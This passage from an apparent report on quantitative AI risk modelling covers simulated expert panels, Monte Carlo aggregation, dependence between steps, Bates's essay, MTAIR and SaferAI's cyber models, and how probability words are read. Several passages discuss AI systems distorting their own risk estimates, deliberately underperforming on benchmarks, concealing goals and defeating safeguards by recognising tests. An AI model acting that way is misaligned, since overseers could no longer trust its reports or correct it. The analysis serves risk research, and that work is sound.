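Even an accurate simulated panel faces an objection that Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity. AI systems would be estimating how dangerous systems of the same kind are. If the training data make a language model underrate some danger, a panel built on that model will too. Jackson and colleagues also warn that, as systems become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their answers may serve aims other than accuracy.

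Benchmark tests like those of Lorenz and Fritz can't rule out deliberate distortion. A system that was trying to hide a danger could answer every checkable question well, distort only the answers that nobody can check, and still produce correlations as good as those in the table.

Nothing in the published results suggests that the models played down the risk. The simulated panels erred in both directions, and the gap on ransoms came from an ambiguous question. SaferAI's low totals are what one would expect from either a system that played down the risk or a cautious estimator, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

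A regulator could use one company's model to assess another company's newest system, since two of the three downloadable models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as GPT-5.1 on the benchmark test. This reduces the danger of a system protecting itself in its own assessment, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

A modeller could also have people estimate a random sample of the parameters and compare their answers with the simulated panel's. If the simulated panel's estimates were lower across the whole sample, the modeller would have reason to distrust its other estimates. The panel could not treat the sampled parameters differently, because it would have no information about which ones people were also estimating.

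Another reply is that human experts aren't neutral either. Some work for AI companies, and others chose their career because they fear AI. But nine people have different interests and make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, while a single language model would bring the same bias to every node of every model. The objection is also stronger for a model of loss of control, where a simulated expert might have to estimate how often systems like itself would deceive their developers, than for a cyber model, where it estimates what criminals would do with a hypothetical tool.

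Contamination is a similar problem. Lorenz and Fritz could check whether the models had memorised benchmark scores, because they knew the right answers. There is no known right answer for the risk of AI catastrophe, and five simulated experts who each put it at about 5% may all be repeating Carlsmith's report, in which case the panel adds nothing to it. Jackson and colleagues also mention deliberate manipulation. Someone who wanted a low estimate could publish many texts arguing for one and wait for developers to include them in training data.

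Finally, policymakers may not accept a simulated panel's figures even if they are accurate. Jackson and colleagues note that human judgement has an institutional standing that automated estimates lack. A minister can question an expert who signed a report, and the expert has a reputation to lose. Supporters can reply that a simulated panel leaves a fuller record, since anyone can read the prompts, rerun the estimate and change an assumption. But the record reveals less than this suggests, because the rationales couldn't explain a nineteenfold difference in the number of attacks.

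Jackson and colleagues suggest combining human and language-model panels. For cyber misuse, language models could answer the questions before the human experts see them. This trial run costs a few dollars and can expose ambiguous wording, like that of the ransom question, which would otherwise take up the experts' time. The experts could then concentrate on the counts, where language models disagree most with people and with each other.

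A trial run with a simulated panel could still reveal badly worded questions about loss of control. But no human panel has worked through a whole loss-of-control model node by node, so nobody can yet measure how far a simulated panel's answers would be from a human panel's.

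## Combining the estimates into a figure for the risk

Whether the estimates come from people or from language models, the modeller has to combine a large set of ranges into one result. The modeller carries each whole range through the calculation instead of multiplying everyone's best guesses. Best guesses are usually the most likely values, and multiplying those gives the wrong answer when the ranges are lopsided. For example, if three independent quantities each have a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 9, the product of the most likely values is 8. The averaging formula SaferAI uses gives each quantity a mean of 3, so their product has a mean of 27.

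### Turning a range into a distribution

For a probability, Murray and colleagues use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β:

density at p ∝ p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

mean = α / (α + β)

most likely value = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

Software tries different values of α and β until the curve matches the expert's answers. If an expert's best guess is 40%, with a 90% range from 20% to 65%, the fit is α = 5 and β = 7. This curve peaks at 40%, but its mean is 41.7% because the range extends further upwards than downwards.

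A count or a sum of money can exceed 1, so it needs a different curve. The PERT distribution is a Beta distribution stretched to fit between a lowest value a and a highest value b, with a most likely value m:

α = 1 + 4(m − a) / (b − a)

β = 1 + 4(b − m) / (b − a)

In the earlier example of criminal groups, a is 5, m is 10 and b is 45, so α is 1.5 and β is 4.5. SaferAI's version also adjusts a and b, because an expert's "highest plausible" value is not an absolute limit.

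These curves rule out impossible values, such as a probability of 120%, but they also make extreme values rare or impossible, which matters most for estimates of damage. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $500 million, the average is about $6 million, and an expert who pictures a typical attack will put the average far too low. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risk where losses have such a long tail, and they recommend modelling the tail separately.

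### One draw, repeated thousands of times

The modeller then uses Monte Carlo simulation, which means repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each repetition in SaferAI's procedure has four steps:

1. Pick one expert at random, with equal chances for all.
2. Draw one value for every parameter from that expert's distributions.
3. Calculate the chance that an attack succeeds, and multiply it by the number of actors, the attempts each makes and the damage per success.
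4. Record the result and start again.

Four invented draws show what the output looks like.

| Expert | Actors | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 3% | $1.5 million | $1.8 million |
| B | 20 | 10 | 5% | $2 million | $20 million |
| A | 10 | 6 | 5% | $2 million | $6 million |
| B | 40 | 12 | 8% | $5 million | $192 million |

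The mean is $55 million and the median is $13 million. One draw accounts for most of the mean, which is common when a model multiplies several uncertain factors. With thousands of draws, the modeller can also estimate the tail, such as the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

Using one expert for the whole draw keeps that expert's answers together. Suppose one expert thinks AI leaves three factors unchanged and another thinks it triples each of them. The total is then multiplied by either 1 or 27, with a mean of 14. If the software picked an expert at random for each factor, the mean would be 8, and most draws would combine the two experts' answers in a way that neither believes.

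Third, the software multiplies the probabilities of the steps along a path. If several independent paths lead to the same goal, it combines them with the OR gate described earlier. Paths that share a step are not independent, because they all fail if that step fails. For example, two routes might begin with the same step, which works half the time, and then need a further step that works 40% of the time on one route and 30% on the other. Treating the routes as independent, with probabilities of 20% and 15%, gives a combined probability of 32%, but the right figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), or 29%. If taking one route rules out the other, the result is an average of the two paths' probabilities, weighted by how often attackers choose each.

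Each draw produces an expected annual damage, so the spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty about that average, not the variation in damage from year to year. If everyone agreed on an average of one attack every ten years at $200 million each, every draw would give $20 million, although about nine years in ten would have no damage and most of the others would have $200 million. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty takes a second loop of simulation, which Murray and colleagues describe but leave out for simplicity. Without it, a modeller can say how confident the experts are that the average annual loss exceeds $1 billion, but not how likely next year's loss is to exceed that amount.

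### When the steps rise and fall together

Five steps that each succeed half the time have a 3.1% chance of all succeeding, if they are independent. Now suppose that they share a cause, such as the attacker's skill. A skilled attacker succeeds at each step 90% of the time and an unskilled one 10% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. Each step still succeeds half the time overall, but the chance that all five succeed is:

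0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%

Allowing for dependence between steps can make the combined figure more than nine times the one that assumes independence, even if nobody's estimate of any single step changes. The same arithmetic applies to five safeguards against a misaligned AI system. If each fails half the time and the failures are unrelated, all five fail together 3.1% of the time. If one thing, such as the system's ability to recognise a test, defeats all five, they may fail together about 30% of the time.

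Dependence instead lowers the overall probability when any one route is enough. With five independent routes at 50% each, the chance that at least one works is 97%. With the attacker's skill as the shared cause, it is 70%, because an unskilled attacker will probably fail on all of them.

The clearest remedy is to make attacker skill a common parent node of all the steps, which gives the 29.5% above. Modellers can then also examine what would happen if fewer skilled attackers took part.

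A modeller who thinks that the steps are related but can't identify why can use a copula, a mathematical function that links several probabilities while leaving each one unchanged. In the most common kind, each step gets a hidden random score and succeeds if the score is above a threshold. The threshold sets the step's own probability, and the correlation between the scores determines how often steps succeed together. For five steps at 50%, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of scores gives a joint probability of one in six, or 16.7%. This is because each score can be treated as one random draw for the step minus another draw that all the steps share, and a step at 50% succeeds if its score is positive. All five steps therefore succeed only if the shared draw is the lowest of the six, and each draw is equally likely to be the lowest.

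Using a copula requires an estimate of the correlation between the variables, which is hard to judge. Copulas with the same overall correlation can also differ a good deal in the probability they assign to everything going wrong at once. And because a copula doesn't represent causes, it doesn't help predict what an intervention would achieve.

Murray and colleagues describe both remedies but used neither in their cyber models. Their conditional questions capture some of the dependence if the experts adjust their answers enough.

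Whole models can also share errors. All nine of SaferAI's cyber models start from benchmark scores, which may be too low because the testers failed to bring out what a system can do or because the system deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such low scores to outweigh every other parameter if a modeller included it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that low scores make an estimate five times too small. If the errors were independent, the chance of all nine estimates being too small would be about one in two million, but if they have the same source, it is 20%.

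### Do long chains push the answer down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named a related problem the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who split an event into many stages and multiply the probabilities will get a number that is too low. According to Jeff Kaufman's response, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, one reason in Yudkowsky's argument is that people tend to give middling probabilities. Someone who lists enough stages can therefore make almost anything look improbable, even if a reader supplies the numbers, and a sceptic has a motive to list more. Twenty stages at 80% each give an overall probability of 1.2%, although 80% looks generous for each one.

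Two other mistakes have the same effect. One is to leave out alternative routes, so that the chain treats a helpful condition as a necessary one. The other is to adjust too little for the success of earlier steps. In the example with the shared cause, an expert who knows that the first step succeeded should raise the probability of the second from 50% to 82%, because the success is evidence of a skilled attacker. Each of the remaining three steps, given that the earlier ones succeeded, should be at about 89% or 90%. An expert who moves only to 60% for every later step gets 6.5% for the whole chain instead of 29.5%. Asking the question in conditional form doesn't prevent this, since the expert has to imagine the evidence instead of seeing it.

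Conditional probabilities can be hard to estimate. At a workshop on the MTAIR project's version of Carlsmith's six premises, participants struggled with the fourth, which concerns power-seeking that causes over $1 trillion of damage. Even if alignment is hard, some developers may have built aligned systems that can help with defence. Early accidents might have led to a strong response, or a system might have become powerful too fast for anyone to react. The estimate has to average over all these scenarios, weighting each by its probability given the first three premises.

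Kaufman had a stake in the dispute, because Yudkowsky's example of an "egregious" case was Kaufman's own breakdown of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman accepts that people can misuse the method. Its defenders can fairly reply that multiplying conditional probabilities is a rule of probability, and that good forecasters do it all the time. Any error must be in the inputs. Critics disagree about which input error matters most. Some blame reluctance to give extreme probabilities, and others blame failure to account for dependence between events.

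Ten independent ways for AI to cause a disaster, each with a probability of only 10%, combine to a 65% risk. Someone who avoids extreme probabilities will overestimate the total when any route is enough and underestimate it when every step is necessary. So the number of stages doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low. A better test is to write the argument both as a list of alternative routes and as a list of necessary steps, or to regroup the stages, as Carlsmith tried.

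### The routes nobody drew

Because SaferAI sets every leak to zero, its modelled total covers only the routes that someone thought of. The missing routes may add little to the risk of a well-studied cyberattack, but they could be the largest part of the risk of loss of control, where nobody has a catalogue of scenarios.

The smaller the modelled risk, the more the leak matters. If Carlsmith's chain gives 5.1% and a reader puts the leak, the chance of catastrophe by some other route, at 5%, the total is 1 − 0.949 × 0.95, or 9.8%. Nearly half of that total then comes from a figure with no argument behind it. Setting the leak to zero to avoid inventing a figure is still a very confident estimate, because it rules out every other route.

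A leak also changes the estimated effect of AI. Suppose an attack has a 6.4% chance of success and AI doubles it to 12.8%. If unmodelled routes work 5% of the time with or without AI, the total chances are 11.1% and 17.2%, so AI multiplies the risk by 1.5 instead of 2. But if AI also opens new routes, raising the leak from 5% to 15%, the second total is 25.9% and AI multiplies the risk by 2.3. Setting the leak to zero could therefore overstate AI's effect if the missing routes exist without AI, or understate it if AI opens them.

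Estimates can also leave out whole scenarios. Murray and colleagues chose theirs partly because such attacks had happened before, and they acknowledge that this favours familiar scenarios. They argue that novel scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk over twelve months. That argument gets weaker over longer periods and doesn't apply to a model of AI takeover by 2070.

### A distribution over probabilities

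Putting a distribution on each premise of an argument, instead of a single number, caused a good deal of confusion about which summary of the result is the probability of catastrophe.

The best-known case is Bates's 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, with questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, close to the Future Fund's own figure of 15%. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each using a random respondent's answer for each premise. The geometric mean of their odds gave the headline estimate of 1.6%. About half of the artificial forecasts were below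 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more.

The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. When uncertain probabilities are multiplied together, one very low value makes the product low, and no high value can offset it because a probability can't exceed 100%. Four premises at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth at 100% leaves that unchanged.

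Suppose an argument has two premises, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Their product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, all equally likely. The median is 9% and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 12.5%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if someone gave each premise 50%. The uncertainty lowers the median and leaves the mean unchanged. Someone who must bet on the event without knowing which of the four cases is real should use the mean, because the event would happen 25% of the time across the four.

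Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted the chance that the galaxy is empty, and uncertainty about the number of alien civilisations raises that chance. If there is an even chance of ten billion civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but the chance of an empty galaxy is 50%. The risk of catastrophe, by contrast, is already a probability, so averaging over its possible values gives the answer directly.

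Readers of Bates's essay made versions of this objection. One asked whether people should ever form their odds by taking a geometric mean over possible worlds. As the section on human panels described, there is a case for geometric pooling when forecasters hold different evidence. But that case is about combining different people's forecasts, and it doesn't make a spread of opinion evidence that the world is safe. Another critic accepted the calculation but objected that it treated the six-premise structure as certain, although doubts about the structure would probably raise the estimate. Bates agreed that this uncertainty mattered and had left it for separate work.

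The mixing of respondents adds a further problem. For two uncertain factors x and y, the mean of the product is:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

The covariance is positive when people who give a high answer to one question also tend to give a high answer to the other. If one respondent says 90% to both premises and another says 10% to both, multiplying each person's answers and averaging the results gives 41%. Shuffling the answers between respondents before multiplying gives 25% on average. People who think alignment is very hard probably also tend to doubt that anyone could contain a misaligned system, so the shuffled forecasts would understate the average and include many combinations that no respondent believes.

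The essay is still useful for choosing what to research. Bates compared the artificial forecasts below 3% with those above 35% and looked for the premises on which they differed most. One was whether an AI system that gains some power could go on to disempower humanity. Non-experts gave people about even odds of stopping it, while experts gave them a one in four chance. Evidence on that premise could change many of these forecasts a lot, whichever summary of the total one prefers.

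### The MTAIR calculation in Analytica

The MTAIR project's numerical model, published in 2023, lets anyone explore the same disagreement in a browser. It uses Carlsmith's six premises and the estimates that Open Philanthropy collected from reviewers of his report. Users can set six sliders, choose which reviewers to include and see how each choice affects the result.

For every premise, the software fits a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over what the probability might be. It does this on a scale of log-odds:

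ln(p / (1 − p)) ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

Here μ matches the median reviewer's estimate and σ the spread between reviewers. The formula keeps p between 0 and 1 while allowing reviewers' estimates to differ by factors of a hundred. The software then draws a value for each of the six premises and multiplies them.

The reviewers' own totals had a median of about 9%. In the fitted distribution, half the draws were below 1%, and about one in ten was above 15%. Part of the gap between 9% and 1% probably comes from drawing each premise's probability independently, as in Bates's essay. The modellers said the premises were probably correlated and that their model left this out. Some reviewers also have blank entries in the results because they didn't accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question. The spread therefore covers only people willing to use his structure, and understates disagreement about AI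 risk as a whole.

The modellers used the software to test Bates's claim. Starting from Carlsmith's numbers, they increased the uncertainty about each premise from zero to a high level. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. The mean fell slightly because they held each premise's median constant, and this decline disappears if one holds each premise's mean constant instead. The modellers concluded that the fall in risk was an illusion.

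They also showed that the illusion reverses when the argument is framed around survival. Carlsmith lists things that must all happen for a catastrophe, but other writers list things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Suppose there are two such requirements, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The median chance of survival is then 9%, so the median chance of catastrophe is 91%, and more uncertainty seems to make the world more dangerous. The mean chance of catastrophe is 75%, the same as with two 50% estimates. The median can't be a good guide to how worried to be if greater uncertainty raises or lowers it depending on whether the author writes about disaster or survival.

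The model also tries to allow for the possibility that the whole six-premise argument is unreliable. Users can give weight to "outside views", which are based on comparing the claim with a class of similar claims. These include the poor record of past predictions of human extinction and the analogy with humans displacing other species. If the premises give 5%, the outside views give 1% and the user gives the premises three times as much weight, the combined figure is 4%. The weights are the user's own judgement, and workshop participants wanted equal weights instead of the model's default. The modellers doubted that any decision based on one aggregated probability would be credible when experts differ so much. The software is more useful for finding out which of one's own estimates matter than for producing a risk figure.

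### What the nine cyber models produced

SaferAI's nine cyber models are the fullest application of the procedure so far. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues ran the models for three scenarios. In the baseline, attackers get no useful help from AI. In the second, they have unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of the Cybench puzzles and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. In the third, AI can do every task in both benchmarks.

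| Result | AI of October 2025, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Expected annual damage | Higher in seven of nine models, with the largest rise for phishing by amateurs |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | Higher in seven of nine, the exceptions being data breaches and state espionage |
| Number of attacks | Largest rises for phishing and data breaches, and a fall for state espionage |

In the third scenario, expected damage was well above the October 2025 level. According to the rationales, this is because later systems might remove narrow bottlenecks, such as a lack of sophisticated technical skill, that current systems could not. The size of the increase was not clearly related to the attackers' skill, so the results support neither the view that AI mainly helps beginners nor the view that it mainly helps experts.

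To find out what drives the increase, Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Because the model multiplies its factors, the method reduces to comparing logarithms:

share of factor i = ln(Uᵢ / Bᵢ) / Σⱼ |ln(Uⱼ / Bⱼ)|

Factor i's share of the increase in damage is ln(Uᵢ/Bᵢ) / Σⱼ ln(Uⱼ/Bⱼ), where Uᵢ is the factor's mean with AI and Bᵢ is its mean without. In the earlier example, AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the probability of success at one step from 0.4 to 0.6, which tripled total damage. The attempts account for ln 2 / (ln 2 + ln 1.5), or 63%, of the increase, and the step accounts for 37%. A factor that falls has a negative share of the increase.

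None of the four factors (actors, attempts per actor, chance of success and damage) was consistently the main driver across the nine models. A factor that was crucial in one model sometimes had a negligible or negative effect in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest factor, and the reasons given included the risk of police attention and limits on criminals' infrastructure. The four factors also contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so estimating any one of them precisely would still leave a wide range.

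Murray and colleagues also looked for signs that AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. They found none for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking small companies rose while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. In attacks on infrastructure, more attackers turned to large targets, but successful attacks increased more against small ones.

Unlikely, very costly outcomes can strongly affect the mean. In the ransomware model that the human panel worked on, the distribution for the total was so skewed that more than three-quarters of the draws were below the mean. For the other eight models, only simulated experts estimated AI's effect, and they showed less uncertainty than people did, so those models' means may leave out such outcomes, which contributed most to the human panel's figure.

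Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and call the results illustrative rather than a forecast. The advice is sound, because the known errors bias the estimates in both directions. Assuming that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't respond makes the estimates too high. The zero leak, the thin tails and the cautious simulated experts probably make them too low. The nine models also don't add up to a total for cyber risk, since each describes one sample scenario from a much larger set.

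They present comparisons within and between models as the more useful output, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out in a comparison. But some errors affect the models unequally. The simulated experts' narrow ranges lowered the mean most where the baseline was most skewed, so a ranking of the nine scenarios by how much AI adds to their risk partly reflects how skewed their baselines were.

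## What is lost when reasoning is turned into numbers

SaferAI's nine totals and Carlsmith's 5% all came from written reasoning. People or language models turned the words into probabilities and the relations between claims into arrows, and part of the reasoning was lost each time. Some of these losses change the total, while others only make it harder to question or update.

### How people read "likely" and "unlikely"

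In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that drafted such estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

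Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meaning of such phrases. They first listed eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but decided that these distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They started from the odds instead and chose five levels.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
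| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent counted "likely" as a synonym for "probable". Kent's scale has no phrase for chances between 12% and 20%, so it could not have expressed the Future Fund's 15% estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI. One colleague objected that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up on making the scale official. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a later survey, which found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

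The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, has an official scale that matches probability phrases to numerical ranges. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood it. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also look up the official scale, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each phrase.

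| Phrase | Official meaning | Median answer, no range in the sentence | Median answer, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When a sentence gave no numerical range, the typical reader assigned "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Even with the range printed beside the phrase, 41% of answers fell outside the official meaning, down from 53%.

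The pattern extends beyond Americans. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, and in all of them people read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The official scale is partly responsible. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, argues that its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than in ordinary usage. A scale based on how people use the words matched about 40% of answers from British and Australian readers, against 26% for the official one.

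Such differences multiply in a risk model. Suppose an author describes five steps necessary for a catastrophe, each "likely" if the earlier ones have happened. If "likely" means Kent's 75%, the probability that all five happen is 24%. If it means 67%, the median answer in the American experiment, the probability is 13.5%. Two modellers who agree with every claim in the text could therefore give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by almost a factor of two.

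### How language models read the same words

In an automated pipeline such as AMTAIR, a language model converts reasoning into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to put a number on each of eleven expressions of probability and compared the answers with a synthesis of 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. Their numbers were mostly close to people's but tended to be somewhat higher, including for negative words such as "unlikely".

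The largest gap between the models and people was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. Some people read the word as close to zero and others as close to 50%. If two necessary steps in an argument are each "possible", multiplying the models' average gives a 26% chance that both hold and multiplying the human average gives 14%, and many readers would agree with neither figure.

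Petridis and colleagues also asked the models to explain each number. This made each model's answers more consistent, but it increased the differences between models. A modeller who gets consistent answers from repeated runs of one model could therefore still be seeing tendencies specific to that model.

They also describe an earlier experiment by Belem and others, in which a model gave the same phrase a higher probability when it judged the statement to be true. The effect was much larger than in people. Suppose a sceptic writes that AI agents are "unlikely" to hide their goals, meaning 20%. A model that rates concealment as common might record 35%. The graph would then present 35% as the sceptic's view, though it partly reflects the model's.

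Conversion also goes wrong when a language model writes the words and a person reads them. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a table of average human ratings for 115 expressions and used it to score the confidence that two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, expressed in their own answers. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on a set of school maths problems.

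Duan and colleagues address this by learning a separate number for each word from how often a model's answers are correct when it uses that word. The method needs many questions with known answers, so it would suit a model's statements about school maths better than its statements about AI takeover. A person who reads "a moderate chance" in a simulated expert's rationale should look for the number instead of supplying their own.

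### What an arrow leaves out

An argument diagram is a graph whose lines run from premises to conclusions. *On Extracting Arguments from Bayesian Network Representations of Evidential Reasoning* (Keppens, 2011), a forensic science paper, compares such diagrams with Bayesian networks. The diagrams can include the rule that justifies a step, called a warrant, and the backing for that rule. They can also show whether two reasons support a conclusion separately or only together. A Bayesian network has only arrows and probability tables, so this information must be converted into numbers or left out.

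Keppens gives the example of a suspect accused of breaking a window. Police find matching glass on the suspect's clothes long after the event. In his invented tables, the chance of finding it is 27% if the suspect is guilty and 0.3% if not. The evidence is therefore 90 times as probable under guilt, which forensic scientists would call "moderate" support on the scale he adopts.

Suppose the defence then shows that the suspect helped to sweep up the broken glass. Like the sprinkler that might explain a wet lawn, this weakens the step from the premise to the conclusion without disputing the premise. Philosophers call this undercutting an inference. The modeller can include it by raising the chance that an innocent suspect would have picked up glass from 1% to, say, 50%. The chance of finding glass on an innocent suspect then rises to 15%, the ratio falls from 90 to 1.8, and the support drops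 from "moderate" to "tenuous".

The objection has changed the answer correctly, but the table now contains only the 50%, not the reason for it. If the sweeping story turns out to be false, someone has to remember why the number is there and change it back. A separate node for "helped to sweep up" would avoid this. A network can therefore accommodate an undercutting objection that concerns an event, provided the modeller thinks to add a node for it.

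Keppens discusses a related case in the same example. Fragments fall from the clothes over time, so a long delay weakens the link between picking up glass and having it found. He calls such a factor an inhibitor. Its arrow in the graph looks like any other, and a reader can tell only from the pattern of numbers in the table that the delay weakens another influence instead of causing anything itself.

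Some objections are about an analogy rather than an event. An expert might estimate a 50% chance that companies would withdraw a dangerous AI agent, on the grounds that airlines ground aircraft after crashes. A critic could reply that aviation regulators can order a grounding, while nobody has that power over AI agents. The modeller can lower the estimate to 30%, but the new figure includes neither the analogy nor the objection to it. MTAIR's map can include analogies only because its arrows can represent evidence as well as causation.

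Turning reasoning into numbers most distorts doubts about the question itself. The takeover graph in the structure section has a yes/no node for whether deployed agents have unintended goals. Someone may think that talk of AI "goals" is confused but still fear that agents could do enormous harm. Their closest available answer is "no". Because the graph defines takeover as the work of agents with unintended goals, "no" makes the risk zero, and the worried critic is counted as someone who sees no danger.

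Translating a network back into an argument doesn't recover what was lost. Keppens wrote an algorithm to do this and tested it on a homicide case. Investigators had examined a bloodstain on the suspect that was unrelated to the crime. The algorithm listed this finding as a reason to believe blood had passed from victim to suspect, with the label "not impossible". The ratio behind the label was 0.7, so the finding counted slightly against the claim. Keppens regards the label as a helpful warning that the step is weak. He also concludes that nobody can fully automate the translation, because each form contains information that the other lacks.

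### One passage, two totals

The structure section turned a short passage about AI takeover into a graph, but different choices would have produced a different graph. One choice concerned complacency. In the passage, small failures of AI agents "might warn us in time", but when these failures end without disaster, companies may also conclude that "failures are cheap to fix".

Suppose two modellers, Mira and Jonas, agree on all the following invented numbers. Both treat rivalry between companies as a fact and assume that no takeover happens if developers respond to a warning.

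| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Companies deploy the agents | 75% |
| Some of the deployed agents have unintended goals | 90% |
| Those agents conceal their goals | 60% |
| A failure becomes public, if the agents conceal their goals | 50% |
| A failure becomes public, if they don't | 90% |
| Developers respond to a public failure | 50% |
| Takeover if nobody responds and the agents conceal their goals | 30% |
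| Takeover if nobody responds and they don't | 10% |

Mira and Jonas disagree about how to interpret the words about failures that do companies little harm. Mira takes them as the reason developers might not respond, which the 50% already covers. Jonas thinks they also describe what companies do next. A company that has ignored a failure without suffering will trust its agents with more money and more computers. He therefore doubles the chance of takeover after an ignored failure, to 60% and 20%, and adds an arrow from warning to takeover.

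The table follows 1,000 cases in which companies have deployed agents with unintended goals.

| What happens | Cases | Takeovers (Mira) | Takeovers (Jonas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure becomes public and developers respond | 330 | 0 | 0 |
| A failure becomes public and nobody responds | 330 | 63 | 126 |
| No failure becomes public | 340 | 94 | 94 |
| Total | 1,000 | 157 | 220 |

The chance that companies deploy such agents is 0.75 × 0.90, or 67.5%. Mira's total is therefore 10.6% and Jonas's is 14.9%. The whole gap comes from the middle row of the table.

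The effect on policy is larger than the gap suggests. In Mira's model, a law making every failure public would reduce the risk from 10.6% to 7.4%. In Jonas's, the risk would stay at 14.9%, because the benefit of extra responses exactly cancels the harm of extra complacency. If he had tripled the chance of takeover instead of doubling it, the law would increase the risk.

Both readings fit the passage, and only its author could choose between them. A reader who sees only one of the two totals cannot tell that the passage could be read another way.

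Mira's 10.6% also looks more exact than it is. If each of the eight shared probabilities were off by ten points in whichever direction lowers the risk, the total would be about 3%, and if each were off by ten points the other way, it would be about 23%. Errors are seldom all in the same direction, but nothing in the passage justifies the decimal place. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were sceptical that more detail would help while data are so poor. Extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy and make the results hypersensitive to poorly supported assumptions.

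### When only the number travels

Suppose two analysts each put the chance that developers withdraw a dangerous agent at 30%. One thinks withdrawal is unlikely because no regulator can order it. The other thinks so because a company that withdraws its product will lose customers to rivals. If a government then creates a regulator with that power, the first reason no longer applies but the second still does. Someone who knows only that both analysts said 30% can't tell whether either estimate is out of date.

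The reasons also matter when pooling the estimates. If both reasons are sound and each analyst had thought of only one, a person who heard both should probably go below 30%, but any average of the two estimates is still 30%. Reasons were lost in practice when Carlsmith's 2022 revision changed only his total.

A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Kent wanted to reserve the word "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to use "chances about even" when the evidence pointed to 50%. In a probability table, both become 0.5, which is also AMTAIR's default for a missing probability.

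Two researchers who give the same probability can respond differently to new evidence if one had more evidence to begin with. Suppose both put the chance that an AI agent breaks a certain rule at 50%. The first has watched it break the rule in 50 of 100 trials. The second has no data and gives that 50% the weight of only two trials. Both then watch ten more trials, in which the agent breaks the rule eight times. The first researcher's estimate moves to (50 + 8) / (100 + 10), or 53%, and the second's to (1 + 8) / (2 + 10), or 75%.

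A 50% estimate that comes from ignorance also depends on how someone divides up the question. Splitting the probability equally between takeover and no takeover gives takeover 50%. Splitting it equally among takeover by a single system, takeover by a coalition of systems and no takeover gives takeover 67%.

Modellers tend to leave out what nobody can estimate. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may in practice yield lower bounds on the risk, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of it.

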